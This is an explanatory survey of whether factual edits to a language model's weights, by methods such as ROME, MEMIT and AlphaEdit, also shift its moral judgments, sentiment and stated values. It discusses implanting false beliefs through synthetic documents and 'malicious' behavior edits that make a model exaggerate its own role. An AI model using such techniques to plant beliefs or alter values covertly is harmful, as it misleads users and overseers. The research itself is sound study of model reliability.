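# Testing whether factual edits to a language model change its values

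## What a factual edit is and what counts as a change in values

Knowledge editing techniques change individual facts in a language model after training. A developer might want a model to name the new prime minister, or to stop repeating an error about a living person, and retraining the whole model for one correction is far too expensive. ROME and MEMIT, two of the best-known methods, write the new fact directly into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The same weights also determine the model's moral judgments, its tone when it describes people, and its answers when asked what matters to it, so editing one fact could change these too. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about what would count as evidence.

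### A fact and the ways to change it

Editing research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the ROME editing method with the example of the Space Needle (subject), its location (relation) and Seattle (object). A factual edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing (Australia, capital, Canberra) to (Australia, capital, Sydney). Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that, in practice, editing directly changes the model's output for a particular prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is". The model's other answers may or may not change to match.

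One way to make the change is to alter the model's weights. According to Meng and colleagues, certain layers in the middle of the network work like a lookup table. They take in a pattern representing the subject (the key) and output a vector carrying what the model has learned about that subject. ROME changes one such layer so that Australia's key returns a vector leading to "Sydney", and it calculates the change to disturb the other entries as little as possible. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes MEMIT as extending the same idea to several consecutive layers.

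A second way leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. Without that text, the model again gives Canberra as the capital. The last way is synthetic document fine-tuning: another model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the new fact were true, and the developer trains the model on them.

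These methods differ greatly in how deeply they implant a fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared all three on 24 false facts in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the altered models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had the fact in the prompt, or had trained on documents, generally used the false fact in tasks like these. Models whose weights had been edited with AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME, mostly did not. Then a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the document-trained models usually kept it, except where the fact was as absurd as gravity following an inverse cube law. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*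 (2026) tried to close that gap by training models to treat facts in the prompt as true. This worked better than plain prompting, but the models still gave up the facts when challenged.

Editing a fact can change a model's moral judgments only if the edit affects more than the sentence that the editor changed. So if someone edits a fact with ROME and no moral answer changes, either the moral answers do not depend on the fact or the edit was too shallow to affect anything beyond that sentence.

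### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Researchers usually grade an edit by three scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalization is how often it does so when the question comes in other words. Locality is how far answers that should not change stay the same. (Many papers write "reliability" for efficacy and "specificity" for locality.)

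*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives examples of three tests for an edit to Tim Cook's employer. The prompt "Tim Cook, who works for" tests efficacy, and "Tim Cook, who is employed by" tests generalization. "Kevan Parekh, who works for" tests locality, because Parekh shares Cook's original employer and the edit gives no reason to change Parekh's. For an edit to pass the efficacy test, the new answer must appear within 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the old answer must not, since a model sometimes starts with the new answer and then reverts.

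The locality score only reflects changes in what its questions cover. In one of their main tests, Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a fact to edit, a paraphrase, and a single unrelated factual statement. Hsueh and colleagues describe a failure that this kind of check can miss. After an edit moves the Louvre to London, the model may become more likely to mention Big Ben in a passage about the Louvre. Neither the factual statements nor the Louvre example involves a moral question. A high locality score is therefore good evidence that an edit left some other facts unchanged, but rather weak evidence that it left the model's values unchanged.

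The phrase "answers that should not change" is also hard to apply to moral questions. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends generalization to any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, and requires identical answers to questions that depend on unrelated knowledge. A moral question could belong to either group, so testers have to decide whether its right answer depends on the edited fact.

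### Moral judgments, sentiment and stated values

"Values" here means the value-laden behavior seen in a model's answers, whether or not a model can really value anything. It covers three outcomes, and a model could in principle change on one but not the others.

A moral judgment is a verdict on an act, such as an answer to the test question "Is it wrong to lie to a friend about where you were last night?" *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks use value statements, scenarios or questionnaires. Some derive their scenarios from ethical theories, and others take everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct. Researchers can also edit a moral judgment directly. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tried to make models say that confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" rather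 than "accountability". That is an edit to a value, but the harder question concerns judgments that nobody set out to change.

Sentiment is the tone a model takes toward a person or a group. A tester can ask the model for "a short description of the people who live in Canberra" and rate the result for warmth or hostility. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They edited biographical facts, for example changing a man's native language from Dutch to English, then let the model write freely about him and checked the text for sexism, xenophobia and similar flaws. Much of their data instead measures how confident the model remains in true facts about people from different groups. A model can become less confident about people's citizenship without describing them any less kindly, so only the free-form text bears directly on sentiment.

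Stated values are the priorities a model gives when someone asks about them. Researchers usually measure them with surveys from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as goals that guide people across many situations. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes the revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, which has 57 items covering 19 values. A typical item is "It is important to him that his country is secure and stable", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. Researchers now give such surveys to many language models. One project in the comparison table of *GYROval* (2026) gave a 57-item Schwartz survey to 30 models, which answered on a nine-point scale.

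Refusing harmful requests doesn't belong on this list because refusal is a poor measure of a model's values, although refusals are easy to count and much of the evidence on edited models concerns them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state toward refusal on a harmless request, it tended to refuse. But when they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, the model generally still answered no under the same push. Training models to accept harmful requests also left the internal signal of harm largely intact. Refusals could therefore drop after an edit without any change in the model's moral judgments. A model's willingness to explain how to pick a lock is also weak evidence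 about its view of lying to friends.

### Warranted and unwarranted shifts

A factual edit should change some of a model's moral answers. People's moral disputes often stem from disagreements about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, where people take opposite sides because they have different beliefs about its effects. Philosophers can agree on this even if they disagree about whether moral convictions are beliefs. A new fact can therefore be a proper reason for a model's moral verdict to change, as it can for a person's.

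A warranted shift is a change in a value-laden answer that a reasonable person who accepted the new fact would also make. An unwarranted shift is a change that the new fact gives no reason for.

The capital-city edit makes the model answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. That claim has no bearing on whether lying is wrong, and it gives no one a reason to like Australians less or to care more about national security. The edit is therefore a clean test, because any ripple effect (a change in answers other than the edited one) on the model's values would be unwarranted.

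The food-additive edit makes the model treat xanthan gum, a thickener in many salad dressings, as poisonous. The sensible answer to "Is it wrong to serve guests a dressing that contains xanthan gum?" then changes from no to yes, and a model that still answers no has failed to apply the new fact. The edit should not change the model's judgment about lying to a friend. A test that counted every changed moral answer as a fault would penalize a model for correctly applying the new fact.

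The food-additive edit also relates to the philosopher Joshua May's distinction between moral performance and moral competence. In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, he describes performance as producing appropriate answers and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that condemns poisoning people might only be repeating a familiar sentence. If changing the fact about xanthan gum changes the model's verdict on the salad dressing but not its verdict on lying, that is at least some evidence of competence.

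Some cases are harder to classify. Whether it is wrong to tell guests that the dressing contains no xanthan gum when it does is a question about lying, but the lie is now dangerous, so a harsher verdict is warranted. Whether sentiment toward the companies that sell xanthan gum should change depends on whether they knew it was poisonous. Hase and colleagues explain that such cases have no clear answer because an edit comes with no source or context, and what follows from a new fact depends on everything else one believes. If xanthan gum is poisonous, perhaps nobody has noticed because the harm is slow, or perhaps regulators covered it up, and only a cover-up would justify distrusting regulators. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

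Slocum and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true and implanting the whole description. This supplies the missing background, but someone still has to decide which moral answers should change as a result, and by how much. Whether a shift is warranted is therefore a human judgment, which is safest to rely on for questions where nearly everyone would agree.

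### Directions and separability

A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond to a direction in that space. For example, moving the point along the harmfulness direction makes the model treat a request as more harmful. Adding a direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering, and Zhao and colleagues used it in the experiment on refusals. Two concepts are separable when changing one inside the model leaves the other unchanged. Their results suggest that changing one concept can affect another without the reverse being true. Steering toward harmfulness made models refuse harmless requests, but steering toward refusal mostly left their judgments of harm unchanged. For a factual edit, the relevant question is whether changing the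 fact changes the value. Complete separability would not always be desirable. If an edit made the model believe that xanthan gum is poisonous but had no effect on its verdict about serving it, the model would keep recommending the dressing.

### Three views and where they part

One view is that a precise edit does not change a model's values. Meng and colleagues reported that ROME could change a fact so that the change carried over to paraphrases but stayed specific to the edited subject. If a model stores facts that separately, the capital-city edit has no obvious way to affect its judgment about lying.

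Another view is that editing gradually damages values along with other abilities. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made sequential edits, one after another in the same model, and found that most methods preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits. If this damage extends to values, the content of the edits hardly matters, and a hundred edits about capital cities could harm a model's answers to moral questions as much as a hundred about poisons.

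The remaining view is that values shift because they depend on beliefs. On this view, the effect of an edit depends entirely on its content, so the food-additive edit should change the verdict on serving the dressing, while the capital-city edit should change no verdict.

The first disagreement is over whether existing tests can detect a change in values. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. Yes-or-no questions about the model's traits and views showed almost no change. In free-form answers, the edited model more often justified harm or deception, but it also tended to ignore the prompt and write about Albanian and Soviet politics. The second disagreement is therefore over how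 to tell a change in values from general damage. The third is over which measure of separability, taken before the edit, best predicts that values will not change. The candidate measures compare the internal traces of two facts, and it would take a further experiment to learn whether they also work for a fact and a value.

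## The case that a precise edit leaves values alone

Researchers who build editing methods mostly argue from how the methods work. If a fact is stored in a known place, and an editor can change it while barely disturbing anything else stored there, then a model's view of lying should survive an edit about capital cities for the same reason that its knowledge of France does. The evidence behind ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit concerns facts and language skills, so applying the argument to values goes beyond that evidence. The argument is still serious because the algebra is explicit enough for researchers to predict how far an edit's effects should spread.

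### Finding the fact

Meng and colleagues located facts with a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the researchers record the model's internal states as it works normally. In the second, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle" as they enter the network, so the model will probably fail to predict "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore a single recorded state, at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state was carrying the fact.

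They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This kind of model alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. At that last subject token, restoring a feed-forward contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. It is still a simplification to speak of "the place where the fact sits", because restoring even the best single state recovered less than half of the lost probability.

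### Writing in the new fact

ROME treats one weight matrix in such a layer, W, as the lookup table, which maps a key k to an output vector Wk. To make Sydney the capital of Australia, the method first finds Australia's key, k\*, by running the name "Australia" through the model after 50 short random prefixes and averaging the resulting keys. It then searches for an output vector v\* that would make the model answer "Sydney". To keep the model describing Australia as a country, the search penalizes changes to the model's completion of "Australia is a". Meng and colleagues call such unwanted changes "essence drift".

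The last step changes W so that k\* returns v\*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing entries least. It summarizes those entries with C, the (uncentered) covariance of the layer's keys, which it estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. Write r for the required output change, v\* − Wk\*, and Δ for the change to the matrix. If K holds the existing keys, the disturbance is the squared size of ΔK, which depends on K only through C. Minimizing it under the condition that Δk\* = r gives

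$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers, here called r, multiplied by a row of numbers. Whatever input the layer gets, the edit can only add some multiple of r to the layer's output.

### How much of the edit reaches another input

To find that multiple for any other key k, multiply Δ by k:

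$$\Delta k = r \cdot \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The key overlap is the fraction of the edit's effect that reaches another input at the edited layer. It is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for an input the edit doesn't affect. A negative overlap pushes the other input's output in the opposite direction.

The C⁻¹ in the formula discounts whatever most keys have in common. Take a toy layer whose keys have two components, the first typically about 10 in size and the second about 1, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their key overlap is (100/100 − 1/1) / (100/100 + 1/1), which is zero. An edit to one input can therefore leave the layer's output for the other unchanged even when their keys are nearly identical, provided that the keys differ in the component that is typically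 small.

The formula also gives a rough size for the average spillover. Averaged over keys from the text that supplied C, the squared overlap is about one divided by the number of components in a key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 components, so a typical edit has about one eightieth of its full effect on a typical token. This is probably the best reason to expect that a capital-city edit won't affect the answer to a question about lying to a friend. The estimate assumes that the words of the question produce keys like those in the Wikipedia sample. It also covers only the edited layer, and later layers could amplify or absorb a small change.

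A bigger gap in the protection is that the key depends on the subject and not on the relation, because the model reads "Australia" before the words that specify the relation. Any sentence that mentions Australia therefore receives roughly all of r, whether it concerns the capital, the climate or the character of the people. Only the penalty on essence drift limits the edit there, and it covers prompts of a single form. So the algebra protects the model's judgment about lying much better than its sentiment toward Australia.

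Tests on facts support the first half of this. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate false edits to GPT-2 XL and checked whether each edit affected other subjects that shared the original answer. The model preferred the true answer to the false one for 78.1% of these neighbors before editing and 75.4% after ROME edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered the figure to 40.4%. In one case, they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After edits with two rival methods, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, but ROME did not change his field. Meng and colleagues warn that checking random unrelated facts is an insensitive test, because spillover mostly affects related subjects. By the same reasoning, a moral question unrelated to the edited subject is about the easiest test for an edit to pass.

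### Spreading the change and projecting it away

ROME writes one fact into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands. MEMIT solves for a whole batch of facts together. With the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the required output changes in R, the change to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

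where C₀ is the average covariance of existing keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count against the new. For a single edit this is nearly the ROME formula. The only difference is an extra 1 in the denominator of the overlap fraction, so that even the edited key gets less than the whole of r from any one update.

MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. It works out what the internal state at layer 8 would have to be for the model to give the new answer, and measures the gap between that and the current state. Layer 3 gets a change meant to close a sixth of the gap. The method then recalculates, has layer 4 close a fifth of what remains, and carries on until layer 8 closes the rest. The reasoning is that smaller changes to each layer disturb less. After 10,000 edits,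 GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, against 27.0% before. (The starting figure is low because GPT-J knew only about a quarter of those facts in the first place.)

MEMIT still has to balance storing new facts against preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and looked for directions in key space that none of those keys use, known as the null space. A projection matrix P then removes every part of the edit outside those directions. The projected edit ΔP satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer's output for every preserved key stays exactly the same, however large the edit.

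That would be a guarantee if unused directions existed, but 100,000 keys are more than enough to span a space with far fewer dimensions. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the true null space normally contains only the zero vector, so an exact guarantee would permit no edit at all. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the sampled keys have an eigenvalue (a measure of how much they vary there) of 0.01 or less. Each edit then leaks a little into the preserved facts. Liu and colleagues measured the leak in Llama 3 8B over 2,000 edits and found that it kept growing, often beyond MEMIT's.

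Sugawara and Okada (2026) note in *FedAlphaEdit* that the projection is also approximate because it comes from a finite sample of keys. This may matter more for values, because the sample consists of encyclopedia facts and the method does not specifically protect the keys of a question like "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" An editor who cared about values could add such keys to the preserved set, but this would leave somewhat less room for new facts.

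Locality scores show that AlphaEdit protects neighboring facts better than MEMIT or ROME, but only partly. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scored 89.5% on neighboring facts before editing. After 2,000 edits, it scored 67.9% with AlphaEdit, 51.6% with MEMIT and 49.4% with ROME. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the AlphaEdit experiment and got 69.0%, though in longer runs the protection broke down by about 5,000 edits. They also tested models that the original work had not covered, and on one of these, Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of the edits succeeded. They suspect the cause is a normalization step that rescales the layer's output after the edit, which would break the assumption that the change simply adds r. The algebra may therefore hold only for some model designs.

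### Editing a moral judgment and looking for spillover

The argument so far is about what should happen to keys at one layer, and the tests described so far used facts. In two other projects, researchers edit a moral judgment rather than a fact and look for changes elsewhere.

In CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies applied the format of fact editing to ethics. They used GPT-4 to write about 1,200 edit templates, 300 for each of four ethical frameworks: deontology (rules), care ethics (relationships), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (consequences). Each template has an action, a verb phrase, a usual judgment and an unusual one. One edit changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Others barely reverse a moral judgment, such as an edit that changes what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism".

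Each template comes with ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb phrase (the relation), and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other actions that still deserve the original judgment. If the edit concerns stealing from a store, for example, a neighborhood prompt might be "Embezzling funds from a company is seen as". Ripa and Davies tested five methods on GPT-2 XL. Besides ROME, these were fine-tuning of one layer, LoRA (which trains small add-on matrices), SERAC (which sends relevant questions to a second model) and IKE (which puts examples of the edit in the prompt). The average scores were as follows, with efficacy under the name "reliability":

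| Method | Reliability | Reworded relations | Reworded actions | Neighborhood change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| IKE | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.0027 |

ROME always installed the new judgment, which usually survived a change of verb but mostly did not survive a change in how the prompt described the action. This is because Ripa and Davies took the key from the last token of the action phrase, so "bending the rules during an exam" has a different key from "cheating on an exam" and presumably gets only part of the change. They suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is spread more widely through the model than factual knowledge is. That may be true, but the choice of key is enough to explain ROME's weakness. The model gave the new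 judgment for only about a quarter of the rewordings, so it's hard to say that its view of cheating changed.

The neighborhood change was 0.0004, meaning that the probability of a judgment on other actions moved by an average of 0.04 percentage points. This appears to strongly support the view that edits are precise, though Ripa and Davies describe their locality prompts and method as limited. They had planned to use the standard locality score, but replaced it with this difference in probabilities because the score came out identical for every method.

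A tiny change is also weak evidence that the edit left values alone if GPT-2 XL gave a word like "accountability" almost no probability beforehand, because that probability had no room to fall. Ripa and Davies measured how much more likely the unedited model was to produce the usual judgment than the unusual one. The gap was clearest for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. ROME's neighborhood change follows the same order, at 0.0013 for utilitarianism, 0.0003 for deontology, and 0.0 for the other two. Four data points can't settle the question, but we would expect this pattern if the near-perfect scores came largely from words that the model was never likely to produce.

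Two smaller experiments suggest more spillover, though still very little. With 30 broad actions per framework, ROME edits carried over to reworded actions more often in the larger Llama 2 7B than in GPT-2 XL (0.47 against 0.30), and the neighborhood change was also greater (0.0014 against 0.0003). When Ripa and Davies used MEMIT to make 300 moral edits at once in GPT-2 XL, reliability was 0.93 and the neighborhood change was 0.0013.

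CounterMoral tests whether a moral edit leaves other moral judgments unchanged. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether such an edit leaves knowledge unchanged. In its method, Behavior Editing, the subject of an edit can be a whole scenario and the object an action. For example, a model asked how it would behave when discussing who contributed what to a group project might originally credit its teammates. A malicious edit makes it exaggerate its own part, and a benevolent edit works in the opposite direction. Other edits change the model's judgment of an action rather than the action it chooses. The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, which range from everyday social norms to dilemmas such as whether a doctor should end a dying patient's life.

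Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on general knowledge and reasoning before and after these edits, averaging over five edits each time. The scores with ROME hardly moved:

| Test | Before | After malicious edit | After benevolent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 62.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
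| Logical inference (NLI) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

The mathematics score is oddly high for a model of this size, so the other three rows are more reliable evidence. They suggest that one can change a model's moral behavior without much harm to its knowledge.

But the same edits also changed the models' answers in other moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues made a single edit and then measured moral accuracy, the share of other scenarios in which the model's answer matched the dataset's label. They found broad shifts across several open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and across all levels of difficulty. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning generally caused larger shifts than putting the edit in the prompt. The knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed, so they would not have revealed these shifts.

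This is hard to reconcile with CounterMoral's near-zero neighborhood change, since both projects used ROME. However, they tested different models and used different measures. CounterMoral tracked the probability of a particular word, while BehaviorBench scored whole answers, which may reveal a change that the word's probability does not. The BehaviorBench result might also come from stock wording that many of its questions share, such as an instruction to reply with A or B. If an edit's key came from that shared wording, the overlap formula predicts that all the questions containing it would receive nearly the full change. The model might then repeat one answer everywhere. Because the datasets balance their labels, this would bring accuracy to around 50% and look like a moral collapse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check which answers changed, as well as how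 many.

### Does the argument run in reverse?

Behavior Editing gives some support to the claim that editing a model's values leaves its factual knowledge unchanged. This does not imply that editing facts leaves its values unchanged, which is the claim at issue here.

At the edited layer, the converse is closer to true than one might expect. The top of the key-overlap fraction stays the same if the two keys swap places, and only the bottom changes. So if an edit to the verdict on cheating sends nothing to Australia's key, an edit to Australia in the same layer sends nothing to the key for cheating. (This is one reason to consider key overlap as a predictor, since anyone with access to the weights can compute it before editing.)

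Later layers have no such symmetry. A moral judgment about an action often depends on facts about it, but the answer to a factual question rarely depends on a moral judgment. Zhao and colleagues found with harmfulness and refusal that influence inside a model can run mostly one way. A model could therefore keep all its knowledge after a moral edit, yet change its moral answers after a factual edit.

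In the food-additive example, the question "Is it wrong to serve guests a dressing that contains xanthan gum?" names the edited subject, so its key overlap at that point is close to 1 and the layer passes on the new information. If later layers use that information, the verdict changes, but this shift is warranted and doesn't count against the edit's precision. The view is therefore most plausible as a claim about unwarranted shifts on questions that don't mention the edited subject.

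A model's answer may stay the same after an edit because its values did not change, or because it did not apply the new fact. Suppose a question describes xanthan gum only as "a common thickener made by fermenting sugar." A person who accepted the new fact about xanthan gum and recognized the description would object to serving it. ROME's low score on reworded actions suggests that the edited model often would not, because the description has a different key from the name. An edit narrow enough to leave unrelated judgments alone can also fail to change judgments that should change.

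The direct test is to edit facts and ask the model moral questions before and after. The ten ROME edits by Pope and colleagues come close to this. Shifts on yes-or-no questions were near zero, as expected if precise edits leave values alone, but the free-form answers changed.

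## The case that editing wears down values along with other abilities

The argument that edits are precise mostly concerns single edits. A developer who uses editing for maintenance will make hundreds, each on top of the last, and the small errors from each edit can add up. Enough of these errors could harm a model's values for the same reason that they harm its arithmetic, whatever the edits are about. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) state the general idea most directly in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, where they argue that each edit changes its fact but also adds unintended noise to the weights, and that this noise accumulates until the model's abilities suffer.

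### How small errors accumulate

The key-overlap formula gives a rough first estimate of how fast the wear builds up. A typical ROME edit in GPT-2 XL has about one eightieth of its full effect on a typical token. If the stray effects of different edits point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The total would be about an eighth of one edit's full effect after 100 edits, and would equal the full effect after 6,400. On this estimate, a few hundred edits about capital cities should hardly change the model's answer to a question about lying.

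Real models fail much sooner, partly because later edits are larger than earlier ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why. In the simplest version of ROME's update, which ignores the covariance C, the edited matrix changes in size as follows:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

Here ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix (its overall size), v_old is the layer's output for the edited key before the edit, and v_new is the output that the edit writes in. The norm grows whenever v_new is longer than v_old. Liu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both vectors rise roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², but that the squared length of v_new rises faster. Each edit therefore increases the norm, which makes the next increase larger. This produces roughly exponential growth, which they confirmed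 by tracking MEMIT edits in Llama 3 and GPT-J.

The growth is large compared with the change from ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues added up the absolute values of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix. After a series of edits, the total had risen 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, show why a large matrix is a problem. They made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. A model's final internal state is the sum of what all its layers contribute. Layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total size of these contributions before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85%.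 The edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model. If a moral judgment depends on unedited layers, their share would shrink too, although Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

Editing also pushes activations out of their usual range. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-style and GPT-style models factual prompts unrelated to the edits, and found that internal states had shifted after 100 MEMIT edits and much further after 500. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, which may be why so many abilities fail together. Activations can shrink as well as grow. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that ROME enlarged the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL while activations shrank, to roughly half their normal size at layer 40 after 2,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential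 Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the failure to damage in the matrix's dominant directions, the input-output patterns it amplifies most, on which general abilities depend heavily.

If growth causes the damage, limiting growth should prevent it. Liu and colleagues rescale each new output vector to a length typical of the unedited model, which keeps the matrix from growing without limit. Gupta and colleagues penalize growth directly, and also stop searching for a new output vector once the new answer becomes the most likely one. With both changes, Llama 3 8B went through 10,000 edits without noticeable loss on six language tasks. This is good evidence that growth causes the damage, but it also means that the damage may be a fault of particular methods and not an unavoidable result of editing. None of the six tasks tests values, including sentiment analysis, which measures whether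 a model can recognize the tone of a text and not the tone of the model's own writing.

"Noise" also poorly describes the effect of a single edit. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on an invented world of 200 entities and 50 relations, so they knew exactly which facts each model held. After a ROME edit, the models kept more than 99% of the facts that shared the edited relation, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject. The overlap formula predicts this pattern because facts about one subject share a key. The damage looks random only after many edits to different subjects accumulate.

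The damage isn't always gradual. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes "disabling edits", single ROME edits that can leave a model repeating one word. These edits make an unusually large change to the matrix, which is also the warning sign in a long series of edits.

### Safety scores in a failing model

Li and colleagues tracked safety scores alongside general abilities as they edited. They took false facts from CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME, and inserted them one after another. For general knowledge, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For safety, they used TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks it to classify statements as hateful or not. The scores for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, in percent, were:

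| Edits | ROME: MMLU | ROME: TruthfulQA | ROME: ToxiGen | MEMIT: MMLU | MEMIT: TruthfulQA | MEMIT: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 50.2 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 49.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. After 50 edits with ROME, truthfulness and general knowledge fall together, as we would expect if editing wears down values along with other abilities. But after 100 edits, the model can no longer answer exam questions at all, and both safety scores return almost to their starting levels.

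They suspect this happens because editing has badly disrupted the model's knowledge. A broken model can still get a respectable result on the two safety tests because the evaluator compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model always picks one. For MMLU, the model has to write its answer, and it scores zero if it writes nothing usable. Several heavily damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models labeled every statement hateful and others labeled every statement harmless. The unedited chat model's 51.8% is worse than always choosing the more common label, so the ToxiGen scores are close to useless as evidence about values.

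After 100 MEMIT edits, general knowledge was almost unchanged, but the TruthfulQA score had fallen from 30.2% to 24.7%. Editing therefore seems to damage truthfulness before it damages knowledge. However, every edit inserted a falsehood, so the drop could come from the content of the edits rather than from noise.

How much ability a model loses depends heavily on the editing method. MEND, which trains a second network to work out each weight change, left the same model at 29.5% on TruthfulQA and 47.3% on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues set out to measure abilities, not whether the edits took hold, so MEND may have avoided the damage or may have changed little. After 10,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, models produced empty or random text, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect".

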